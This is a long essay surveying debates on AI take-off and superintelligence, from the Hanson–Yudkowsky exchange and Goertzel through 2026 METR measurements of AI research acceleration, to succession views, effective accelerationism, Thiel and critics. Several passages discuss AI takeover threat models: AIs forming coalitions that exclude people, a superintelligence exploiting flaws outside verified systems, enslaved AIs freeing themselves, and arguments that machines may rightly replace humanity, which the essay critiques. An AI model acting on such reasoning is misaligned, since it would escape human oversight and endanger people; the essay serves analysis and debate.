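Hanson started with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people make better versions of other tools, and sometimes a group of tools can improve one another in a loop. UberTool plans to spend millions on such a loop, keep the results to itself, and then, once its costs are low enough, expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

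Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that spent years on this, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

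Hanson based his case for shared growth on economic history. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement that had a lasting effect on the world economy's growth rate. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. He accepted that another jump was possible, perhaps to an economy that doubled every month or faster, but he thought many people and firms would share the growth.

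Hanson argued that the winners' share had fallen over time. The ancestors of present life seem to have left no trace of any rival form of life, while farming and industry spread to many peoples. He attributed the change mainly to information becoming easier to copy. Three cases are a small sample, though, and even industry was shared only in a relative sense, since the first industrial countries conquered a large part of the world before their methods spread.

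He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The main ones fall into two groups:

| The leader gets further ahead when | The others keep up when |
|---|---|
| Competitors start with very different resources | They can see and copy one another's work |
| Past wins bring resources that help to win again | They use the same standards |
| Success depends on a few crucial choices | They need one another's products |
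| The first to seize a resource can defend it cheaply | They own shares in one another |

Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage gained from past wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped his team write and share documents, but the people designing the next tools still had the same brains. An AI that improved its own reasoning would be improving the ability it used to make further improvements.

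Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much each gain in an AI project would contribute to further gains. Suppose each gain makes possible another *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to a total of 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else runs out. Yudkowsky compared this with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies away if each splitting atom sets off slightly fewer than one more on average, and grows if it sets off slightly more. He expected a good enough AI to pass that point inside a single project. Hanson thought most of any project's progress came from the rest of the economy, so its own *k* would be small. He told Yudkowsky that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs would gain more from past wins than human teams do.

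They also disagreed about what could settle the question. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that had already worked on familiar cases, such as the economics of innovation and growth, when predicting something nobody had seen. Yudkowsky thought those cases could not test his claim, because human brains had stayed much the same throughout them. He used the beginning of life and the evolution of human intelligence as precedents instead.

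Yudkowsky answered Hanson's question about the investor by saying that UberTool would have to be doing something as important as the invention of brains or industry, and that farming set "too low a standard". He would also distrust a company that talked about its return on investment, because people who expected to take over the world would not talk that way. That tests the founders' sincerity, but sincere founders can be wrong. Hanson's standard is better at catching bad theories, but it would also reject a correct forecast of something truly new.

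### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel expected a fairly quick take-off, and he wanted to build AGI anyway. He had been the Singularity Institute's director of research. In October 2010 he published a blog post rejecting what he called its "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design proved to be safe will very probably end the human race. He said he could not find a full written argument for this, so he put one together himself:

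1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a fast take-off is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. A fast take-off is therefore very likely to be fatal unless the AI had a provably Friendly design.

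He accepted step 1 but thought it irrelevant, since nobody builds an AI by choosing a mind at random. He rejected step 2 as unproven, pointing out that human values had changed enormously since the Stone Age. He thought step 3 was possible, but only after an AI had become very capable. Without step 2, step 4 does not follow. He proposed building modest systems, teaching them much as people teach young children, and developing a theory of safety from the results. This would work if an AI's dangerous tendencies appeared while it was still weak. Yudkowsky worries that a system that behaves well while it is weak may stop doing so once it is strong.

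Five years later, Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book at length under the same title, *Superintelligence*. He wrote that every big idea in the book had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's work. He agreed with both men on a good deal. He thought human-level AI was one or two decades away and would change the world in much less than the 16 years Kurzweil allowed. He also accepted that a superintelligence would differ from a person far more than Einstein differed from a village idiot.

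He had two main objections to their reasoning. First, he thought they described how a disaster could happen and then wrote as if they had shown it was likely. Second, he thought Bostrom's point from 2002, that even a 1 per cent risk deserves attention, supported safety research much better than it supported restricting who may build AI, because such restrictions have serious drawbacks and need an estimate of the risk to justify them.

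Goertzel also objected that they treated every AI as a "reward-maximizer", a machine that does whatever earns the highest score. He granted that a very capable machine of that kind with a foolish goal would be dangerous, but he did not think AGI had to work that way. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of Weinbaum and Veitas, two researchers at the Global Brain Institute, who see a mind as organising and changing itself in close contact with its surroundings. In practice, developers have relied heavily on rewards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. That makes the objection less reassuring, though a system trained with rewards does not necessarily become a reward-maximizer.

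Goertzel also disliked what he saw as elitism. He thought Bostrom hinted at it, while Yudkowsky stated openly that it might be best for a small elite to develop advanced AI in secret. Goertzel preferred to work in the open, and in 2008 he helped start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In Hanson's terms, openness keeps competitors close together. Whether that makes people safer depends on how many powerful AIs would be lethal. If nearly all would be, publishing the design gives more people the chance to build one. If most are manageable, the greater danger is that one group will have the only one. Goertzel had an interest in the answer, because he was running an AI company when he wrote the review.

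### Markets, many minds and the singleton

Bostrom had suggested in 2002 that a singleton, or single supreme power, might be the only remedy for ruinous competition. To many of the libertarians around the Extropians, a singleton seemed worse than the competition. Their reasons came partly from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that nobody can plan an economy well from the centre because the knowledge needed is scattered among millions of people. He gave the example of a tin mine closing, which raises the price of tin and leads manufacturers everywhere to use less of it without needing to know why. Hayek called this kind of order spontaneous, and More included "spontaneous order" among the Extropian Principles until 1998.

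Mark Miller, a computer scientist, applied the same idea to software. In 1988 he and Drexler published a set of papers on agoric computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. An operating system usually decides centrally which programs get processor time and memory. In their design, programs would trade these resources with one another, and prices would direct the resources to where they were most useful. Miller is now chief scientist at the company Agoric, according to the Foresight Institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids*.

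In 2025 Miller and Yudkowsky discussed superintelligence for four hours at the Foresight Institute, with its co-founder Christine Peterson as moderator. They had similar long-term goals, but Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty banning anyone from building superintelligence. Miller thought a pause would make a singleton more likely, and he considered a singleton the greatest danger, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*.

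A pause could lead to a singleton in at least two ways. A secret project that broke the pause and succeeded would have no competitors. More and Bostrom also feared an authority strong enough to catch every cheat, which might itself become the single power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly answers the second worry, because its inspectors have wide access but do not govern anyone. But AI is harder to monitor than uranium, as Sandberg pointed out, and the computers that train it also do a great deal of harmless work.

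Miller wanted to decentralise power and preserve human institutions as AI develops, according to the Foresight Institute's *ASI Risks*. His approach relies partly on computer security to keep AI systems from seizing what belongs to others. The two men discussed seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof that its code does what its designers specified. It gives each program only the access that someone has explicitly granted. They also discussed Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by rapidly reading neighbouring rows. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. Systems like seL4 can make a computer much harder to attack, but a superintelligence could search for flaws in whatever the proof leaves out.

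They also discussed whether AIs would form coalitions that excluded people. The programme notes link to a paper, co-written by Yudkowsky, which shows that two programs that can read each other's code can each prove that the other will cooperate, even in a game where each would do better by cheating. AIs might therefore be able to make deals they could trust completely. People could not join on the same terms, since nobody can read a person's code.

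Miller's balance of power would protect people only if they had something the AIs needed, or if the AIs wanted to keep the laws that protect everyone's property. Hanson has argued that AIs would want to keep those laws because they would need them to deal with one another. That is plausible while people own most of the wealth and run the courts, but doubtful once AIs can write and enforce their own laws. Yudkowsky thinks a balance among AIs would not protect people if none of the AIs cared about them. He also has less reason than Miller to fear a singleton, since he expects any superintelligence built by present methods to be lethal whoever controls it.

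Hayek's argument that planners cannot gather scattered knowledge is weaker against a superintelligence than against a government ministry, since a machine could take in far more of it. The libertarians can reply that a world full of superintelligences would also be far more complicated to plan. Their argument about power, that nobody could correct a singleton with bad aims, applies however clever the ruler is.

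### What AI research looked like in late 2026

By 2026 AI companies were using AI for much of their own research, so people could begin to measure the feedback that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent several months studying Anthropic with access to its internal data. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's own work probably caused most of this speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded that AI might be less than a year from being able to improve itself without human help.

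Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, it counts for Yudkowsky on one point. Hanson had argued in 1998 that progress had not sped up when computers did, and now AI does seem to be speeding up the work of making better AI. It does not show that *k* is above 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made this distinction by splitting the loop into three steps:

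1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour adds to the total research effort, which also needs computing power for experiments.
3. More effort produces better AI.

Davidson thought the evidence for the first step was much stronger than he had expected. The second step could still hold the process back because AI workers, like the fast minds More imagined in 1998, would have to wait, in their case for computers to run their experiments. Progress has doubled in speed without hitting this limit, so Davidson ruled out the strictest versions of the argument, but he thought a limit might still appear later. He thought a runaway loop "could go either way". He added that even without one, full automation would make progress two or three times faster, and that people could not handle that either.

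METR also ran a cleaner experiment, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned researchers to one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and a program's speed is easier to measure than success in much other research.

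METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It was about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single figure. In a foom, doubling times would keep shrinking, so a constant doubling time, however short, is not a foom.

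The same models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports, however, that newer models improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI likewise found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

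OpenAI measures its AI agents on tasks its own researchers give them. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI still considers people central to the work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

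The futurist Ramez Naam used these figures to argue against forecasts of an imminent take-off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculated that forecasts based on METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data at an 80 per cent success rate, and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Both results suggest that real jobs are much harder for AI than tests are. They are weaker evidence of a slow take-off, because OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months.

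Events have so far favoured Hanson's view of who would be ahead. The two models that topped Epoch AI's index in November came from rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and each relied on vast computing power and a great many staff, whereas Yudkowsky had once thought a small private team would be enough. But Hanson expected rivals to keep up because information leaks, and companies now work hard to prevent leaks. Anthropic said it removed material from METR's assessment because the information could speed up other developers. It also has stronger models than the public can use. If AI takes over most research, a company's lead may depend on designs its competitors never see. Neither METR's reports nor OpenAI's measure how large such a lead would become.

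Nobody has tried a worldwide ban, so Miller's prediction about a pause remains untested. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A voluntary slowdown needs no world authority, which removes one of Miller's two possible routes to a singleton. The other remains, because a company that kept going while its rivals waited would gain the lead.

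## The dispute over whether machines may replace humanity

Most people who debate how to control a superintelligence assume that humans ought to survive it. But some transhumanists think that machines with better minds could rightly replace humanity, and a few look forward to it.

Three positions are easy to confuse, because their supporters all talk about posthumans, uploading and settling space:

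- Enhancement: humans should become more than human themselves.
- Protection: AI should serve people and keep them safe.
- Succession: it is acceptable, or even good, for AI to take humanity's place.

A person can hold more than one of these positions. Yudkowsky wants people to make themselves more intelligent first, and wants any superintelligence they later build to protect them. Liron Shapira called himself a transhumanist in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, a 2026 episode of his podcast about the danger from AI. He said he could accept a future without biological humans if uploads or other worthy descendants lived in it. He also put the chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2050 at about 50 per cent.

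### The case for each position

Enhancement starts from things people already want, such as health, a good memory and more time. The Italian writer Giulio Prisco met Max More through the Extropians list in the late 1990s. In *A conversation with Max More*, he reports that they both still believe in morphological freedom, each person's right to alter their own body. Superintelligence adds another reason for enhancement, since people who cannot compete with such a machine might join it.

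The weakest premise in the case for merging with AI is that a person joined to a far more capable machine would still be in charge. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the attached AI performs 10²⁰, the brain does at most about a thousandth of the computing. Whether the person decides anything then depends on the AI's goals, so merging still requires giving the AI the right goals. Improving the brain itself would avoid this problem, but would probably take longer than companies will take to improve AI.

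The argument for protecting humanity is that people already exist and have lives to lose, while a future AI has no wishes until someone builds it. Builders who can choose its goals have no good reason to choose goals that harm everyone. The weakest premise is that builders can choose an AI's goals, which Yudkowsky denies for present methods. Also, if AIs turn out to have experiences, building them to serve people starts to look like slavery, even if they enjoy the work. Defenders can reply that an AI could have its own projects and still leave people safe, but this gives up the demand that it serve people.

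The argument for succession has several steps:

1. What makes a being valuable is its mind, not its species or the material it consists of.
2. AIs could have minds as valuable as human ones, or more so.
3. Every human generation already gives way to descendants with different values.
4. So if AI takes humanity's place, nothing valuable need be lost.

Anyone who hopes to be uploaded has to accept something like step 1. The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 4, because AIs that *could* have valuable minds are not necessarily the AIs that will win. Step 3 also blurs the difference between dying out and being killed. Parents die of old age after raising their children, and if humanity dwindled over centuries because people had fewer children, that might wrong nobody, whereas a machine that killed eight billion people would wrong all of them, however admirable it was.

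### Mind children and artilects

Moravec, a respected scientist who later gave the keynote at the Extropians' first conference, advocated the idea in *Mind Children* in 1988, before the Extropians had a mailing list. He borrowed a theory from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought that life began with clay crystals and that the carbon molecules they used eventually took over from them. Moravec expected machines to take over from people in a similar way. Culture already passes from one generation to the next outside the genes, and he thought it would no longer need human bodies once machines could maintain and improve themselves. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while and then fade away like elderly parents.

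Moravec did describe a way for people to become machines themselves. He imagined a robot surgeon scanning a patient's brain layer by layer and replacing each layer with a simulation, until the whole mind ran on a computer. But he thought even these minds would have to go on discarding parts of themselves to keep up with their competitors. In the long run, his version of enhancement therefore ends with machines replacing humanity, which is close to what Bostrom classed as an existential disaster in 2002.

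The comparison between machines and children was weak in 1988, when AI had inherited very little from people. It fits language models better, since they learn from human writing. But children also inherit brains much like their parents', with the same capacity for affection and pain, and nobody has shown that language models feel affection, even though they can write about it.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to grow artificial brains from evolving circuits, predicted a war over whether to build machines that could replace humanity. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expected them to be trillions of times more capable than a person. "Cosmists" would build artilects even at the risk of human extinction, "Terrans" would fight to stop them, and "Cyborgists" would try to become artilects themselves. He thought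 the war could kill billions of people late in this century. De Garis called himself a Cosmist and saw building godlike minds as close to a religious purpose, but the possible consequences troubled him. His forecast assumes that both sides would be ready to kill over a machine that does not exist yet. People who now want a treaty against superintelligence hold a milder version of the Terran position.

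Goertzel, who worked with de Garis at Xiamen University in China, used the word "cosmism" differently. His *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) drew on the Russian Cosmists, including the nineteenth-century philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who believed that humanity's common task was to resurrect its dead. Goertzel's basic values were joy, growth and choice, for minds of every kind. The book includes ten convictions, mostly written by Prisco, among them that people will merge with technology and that some will choose to remain human. Because Goertzel values choice, people who want to stay as they are have a claim to do so, which de Garis's Cosmists were willing to override. The criticism that cosmism is a plan to replace humanity therefore fits de Garis better than Goertzel.

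### Recent defenders of succession

By the 2020s some well-known researchers supported the idea. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Hanson, who counts AIs as humanity's descendants, wrote the same year that most fear of AI is fear of the future, since descendants have always ended up with values that would have shocked their ancestors. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, sets a higher standard with his "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would want it to decide the future of life. He uses the idea to argue against rushing to build lesser minds.

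Shapira accepts Faggella's idea in principle but thinks Hanson's view is too permissive. Someone who calls every future AI a descendant may end up endorsing whatever conquers the world, even if it is worth no more than a cancer.

Shapira's guest in the 2026 debate, an accelerationist who goes by Lumpenspace, defended a similar view. He put the chance of a universe with nothing of value near zero. He gave a future with no biological humans perhaps a 30 per cent chance, probably within two generations, and thought that would be fine. He said people would be "superseded", and that very little of what he valued in humanity was shared with monkeys.

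Lumpenspace rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He argues that, from ants to mice, cats and people, cleverer animals care more about becoming cleverer. He adds that a mind that pursued anything else would lose to minds that kept improving their understanding. He concludes that a machine would never fill the universe with paperclips, because that is boring.

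These points do not refute the thesis. More intelligence helps with nearly every goal, so a machine built to make paperclips would pursue it too, and use it to make paperclips. Competition may favour clever minds without favouring anything else that people care about. Boredom probably evolved because it made animals explore, and a machine need not have it.

Lumpenspace's better argument was that an Australopithecus, one of the ape-like creatures from which humans probably descend, would have been terrified by a modern city. He was glad that such creatures had not managed to "align us". Shapira preferred to compare modern people with humans of the last few thousand years. He guessed that at least 20 per cent of everyone who ever lived would approve of modern life on the whole, even if they hated parts of it, because human values had changed without being abandoned. Lumpenspace thought most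 people from the past would be horrified.

Neither could test his guess, but Lumpenspace is surely right that a less intelligent creature can misjudge its successors. His gladness is weaker evidence than he thinks, because the winners of any such contest will tend to approve of the result, whatever they are like. A paperclip maker able to judge the matter would also prefer that humans had failed to align it.

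Prisco reached a gentler conclusion in his Mindplex commentary on the Humanity+ debate of January 2026. He wrote that the future belongs to superintelligent AI and that people should get used to seeing AIs as conscious persons and "our mind children", Moravec's phrase. He wants people and AIs to live together, with trade and concessions on both sides. He warned that AIs treated as slaves would find ways to free themselves.

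Prisco rejected Yudkowsky's worry about opaque machines because people are opaque too. He argued that even friends sometimes act unexpectedly, and he thinks some misalignment drives progress. But friends have similar brains, people can judge them by decades of behaviour, and no single friend could kill everyone. Prisco was also encouraged by Kurzweil's prediction that people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not science proves it. This should worry those who argue for succession, because if Kurzweil is right, people could hand the world to machines that feel nothing and never notice the mistake.

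### The physics of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Four people using pseudonyms started it online in May 2022 with a newsletter. The best known called himself Beff Jezos, after Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) recounts how Forbes revealed him to be Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name plays on effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes this as a jab and says e/acc is clearer about its enemies, AI safety and effective altruism, than about its aims.

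Its founders did offer a theory. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, a measure of disorder.
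3. Life does this well, intelligence helps life find resources, and capitalism is a larger intelligence that moves resources to whoever uses them best.
4. People should speed the process up and so follow the "will of the universe".

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics, places step 2 at the core of the movement. The founders derived it from a result associated with the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process running backwards. If a process produces an amount of entropy σ, in suitable units, then

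P(forwards) / P(backwards) = *e*^σ

A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very hard to reverse, but it isn't necessarily more likely than the alternatives, because that also depends on how easily each can start. Diamond would release energy by turning into graphite, but the energy barrier is so high that diamonds last for billions of years. Step 2 needs a much stronger claim than the equation provides.

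The founders also cited a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher to argue against regulation. In its simplest form, the theorem is that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half a population leaves one offspring each and the other half three, for an average of two. If the offspring each leave as many as their parents did, a quarter of the next generation will leave one and three-quarters will leave three, so the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would have stayed at two. The founders concluded that governments should not suppress variety among companies and technologies.

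But fitness here means only the number of descendants. A company that poisons a river may grow faster than one that does not. The example also assumes that failed variants disappear without harming the rest, whereas people who worry about superintelligence fear a variant that kills the others.

Step 4 would not follow even if the physics were right. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The doctor might be right about the nutrients, but that would be no reason to let her die. And if the universe favours these futures as strongly as the founders believe, it is unclear why anyone needs to speed them up.

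The founders of e/acc wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Beff counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who think intelligence must move out of biological bodies to reach the stars. He and bayeslord compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They dismissed the fear that unconscious machines might win, because such "zombie" minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They supported this only by assuming that consciousness appears once intelligence grows large enough. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that competition might favour minds without consciousness, and nobody knows enough about consciousness to say which view is right.

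### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the early web browser company Netscape, gave the movement money and fame. His investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, which named Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen denied that the manifesto was political or utopian, but *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) argues that it is both.

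404 Media reported his most extreme claim, that holding back AI "is a form of murder", and his list of enemies, which included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle. The murder claim restates More's argument from ageing in harsher words and, like that argument, does not count the people AI might kill.

Andreessen, though, did not want machines to replace people. He wrote that the machinery of technology and capital works for people and may be the most pro-human thing there is. He shares the aim of making AI serve people and trusts markets to achieve it, while Verdon is content for intelligence to outgrow humanity. Many supporters put "e/acc" after their names online without having to choose between these two views.

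Verdon calls e/acc a framework that others can adapt, and Buterin, one of MIRI's largest donors, adapted it into "d/acc". Much like a 2002 suggestion by Bostrom, d/acc would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software. *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm, records an April 2026 debate between Verdon and Buterin over whether anyone can or should steer the progress of AI.

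### Whether effective accelerationism descends from the Extropians

More thinks e/acc has roots in transhumanism. In November 2024, he told readers of his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, about an essay he had written on the subject. In the summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wrote of e/acc's "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism". By calling the roots "unacknowledged", he concedes that e/acc's founders did not credit his movement.

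The *Notes* do credit Nick Land, a British philosopher, for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Their name for the end point, the "technocapital singularity", also comes from a 1994 essay of his. The link to Land rests on that credit and the borrowed phrase. In the 1990s he belonged to a group at Warwick University whose thinking the newsletter Ecstatic Integration describes as "a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism". He wanted technology and capital to accelerate beyond the human, with little concern for what happened to people on the way.

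The best evidence that the Extropians inspired e/acc is also a word, the name of Verdon's computing company, Extropic. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports that the company raised $14.1 million. Verdon probably knew the word "extropy", but he may have liked it for its physics, since the company designs computers that exploit thermodynamics. The clearest personal link is Prisco, who wrote in the same post that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" to the extropy he discovered in the 1990s. But he was welcoming a movement that other people had already started. A few recruits and a company name do not show that the Extropians inspired it.

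Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. Both movements admire markets, distrust planners and want to settle space, but Hayek's readers admired markets and distrusted planners long before 1988. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, placed e/acc and effective altruism an inch apart on an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide, arguing that their visions of the future are nearly identical. That similarity doesn't show whether one movement learned from the other.

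Setting the *Notes* beside More's 1998 Principles brings out some large differences:

| | More's Principles | The e/acc *Notes* |
|---|---|---|
| What should grow | Intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve | Civilisation, by capturing ever more energy |
| Who decides | Individuals, each for themselves | Competition among people, companies and states |
| Use of physics | "Extropy" is a metaphor for a set of attitudes | Thermodynamics shows which way to go |
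| Dangerous technology | Develop it carefully, without stifling it | Have "faith" in the process of adaptation |

The founders of e/acc believed that, unlike transhumanists, they had no loyalty to biology. Max More rightly called this contrast mistaken, since many Extropians hoped to leave their biological bodies by uploading. The actual difference is that an Extropian who uploads wants to survive with his own memories and projects, whereas Verdon's argument requires only that intelligence spread, whoever has it. More also criticised the command to follow the universe's will, but he judged e/acc "more right than wrong" and proposed a version devoted to longer life.

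### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's most important donor in the 2000s, changed sides in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky. In a January 2023 speech at the Oxford Union, he recalled that the institute had set out to make AI friendly, but that by about 2015 its people seemed to be working less hard on AI and had become gloomier about it. He also attacked Bostrom for suggesting that protecting civilisation from dangerous inventions might require much stronger policing and global governance. By then he thought the people warning of disaster were a bigger threat than the technology.

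Thiel gave this a religious form in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world before Christ returns. Woodhouse reported in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that Thiel applied the name to people and forces opposed to technological progress, and gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg as his main example. Thiel told Douthat that technology had stagnated everywhere except in AI. He blamed people who prophesy doom and, as he sees it, want a single authoritarian world government.

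Woodhouse is a critic, and his summary is blunter than Thiel's argument. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist is chiefly a ruler who wins power by promising to save people from catastrophe, and people who talk constantly about existential risk prepare the way for him. More and Miller have the same reasonable fear of a tyrant, without the theology. But that fear is not evidence about whether the machine would kill people, and someone choosing between the two dangers needs to estimate both.

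Douthat also asked Thiel whether he wanted the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes. He added that he wanted people to be transformed far more radically than medicine now allows, into beings with immortal bodies. That is much closer to what More hoped for in 1990 than to anything in Verdon's physics.

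## How critics have used the shared history

Thiel's talk of the Antichrist was unusual mainly because he aimed it at people who wanted to slow AI down. Since the 1990s, critics have more often compared transhumanism itself to a religion. Since 2023, some have argued that AI safety inherited both transhumanism's religious character and its prejudices.

### The cult label

McClellan visited the Extropians for a sceptical cover story in the Observer in 1995. McClellan reported that they had about 360 paid-up members, with another 500 people reading the mailing list, and that their institute was barely covering its costs. They had a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with both people reaching up. More told McClellan that private owners would take better care of the air and the oceans, and that the benefits of new technology would eventually trickle down to everyone.

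The word "cult" appears only in the strapline. In the article, McClellan called the Extropians "a loose association". He admitted that he felt drawn in by More's calm way of arguing, and noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

A more serious version of the cult charge appeared in the comments on Amor Mundi, the blog of Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley. One commenter called Yudkowsky's followers a cult, using the definition in *The Guru Papers* by Joel Kramer and Diana Alstad, which describes a cult as a group that believes its leader is infallible and allows nobody to challenge that leader. The Extropians do not fit that definition. Hanson, Bostrom and Finney all criticized Yudkowsky's claims in detail on the group's mailing list, and More doubted the Singularity that many of his own members expected.

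The word "cult" fits the Singularity Institute a little better, since Yudkowsky supplied most of its ideas and SL4 attracted people who already accepted them. But Goertzel, its former director of research, publicly rejected its central claim, and Karnofsky published his long critique on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky had founded. Readers who accept the label also have no reason to examine the arguments. Good's case that machines could design better machines does not depend on the customs of the people who believed it.

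### Carrico and the "superlative"

Carrico knew the movement well. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom and James Hughes had founded. He supported experimental medicine for anyone who freely chose it, but he objected to a way of talking about technology that he called "superlative."

Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, began with theology. Believers have traditionally given God three unlimited attributes, and theologians have struggled to make them fit together. For example, a being that can do anything seems unable to know in advance everything that will happen. Carrico thought transhumanists had turned each attribute into a technology, which made an incoherent wish look like an engineering goal. He also thought each goal got whatever real meaning it had from an ordinary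 good that people have to secure together, through politics:

| God's attribute | Transhumanist goal | Ordinary good behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everything | Superintelligence | Knowledge that people can justify to one another |
| Being able to do anything | Superlongevity | Healthcare that people freely choose |
| Being perfectly good | Superabundance | Wealth held in common |

He believed the damage was political. In a passage reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he argued that superlative talk stirs up panic and greed, and makes complicated changes look like a simple story of apocalypse or escape. People who expect a machine to end scarcity have less reason to argue about who gets medicine now.

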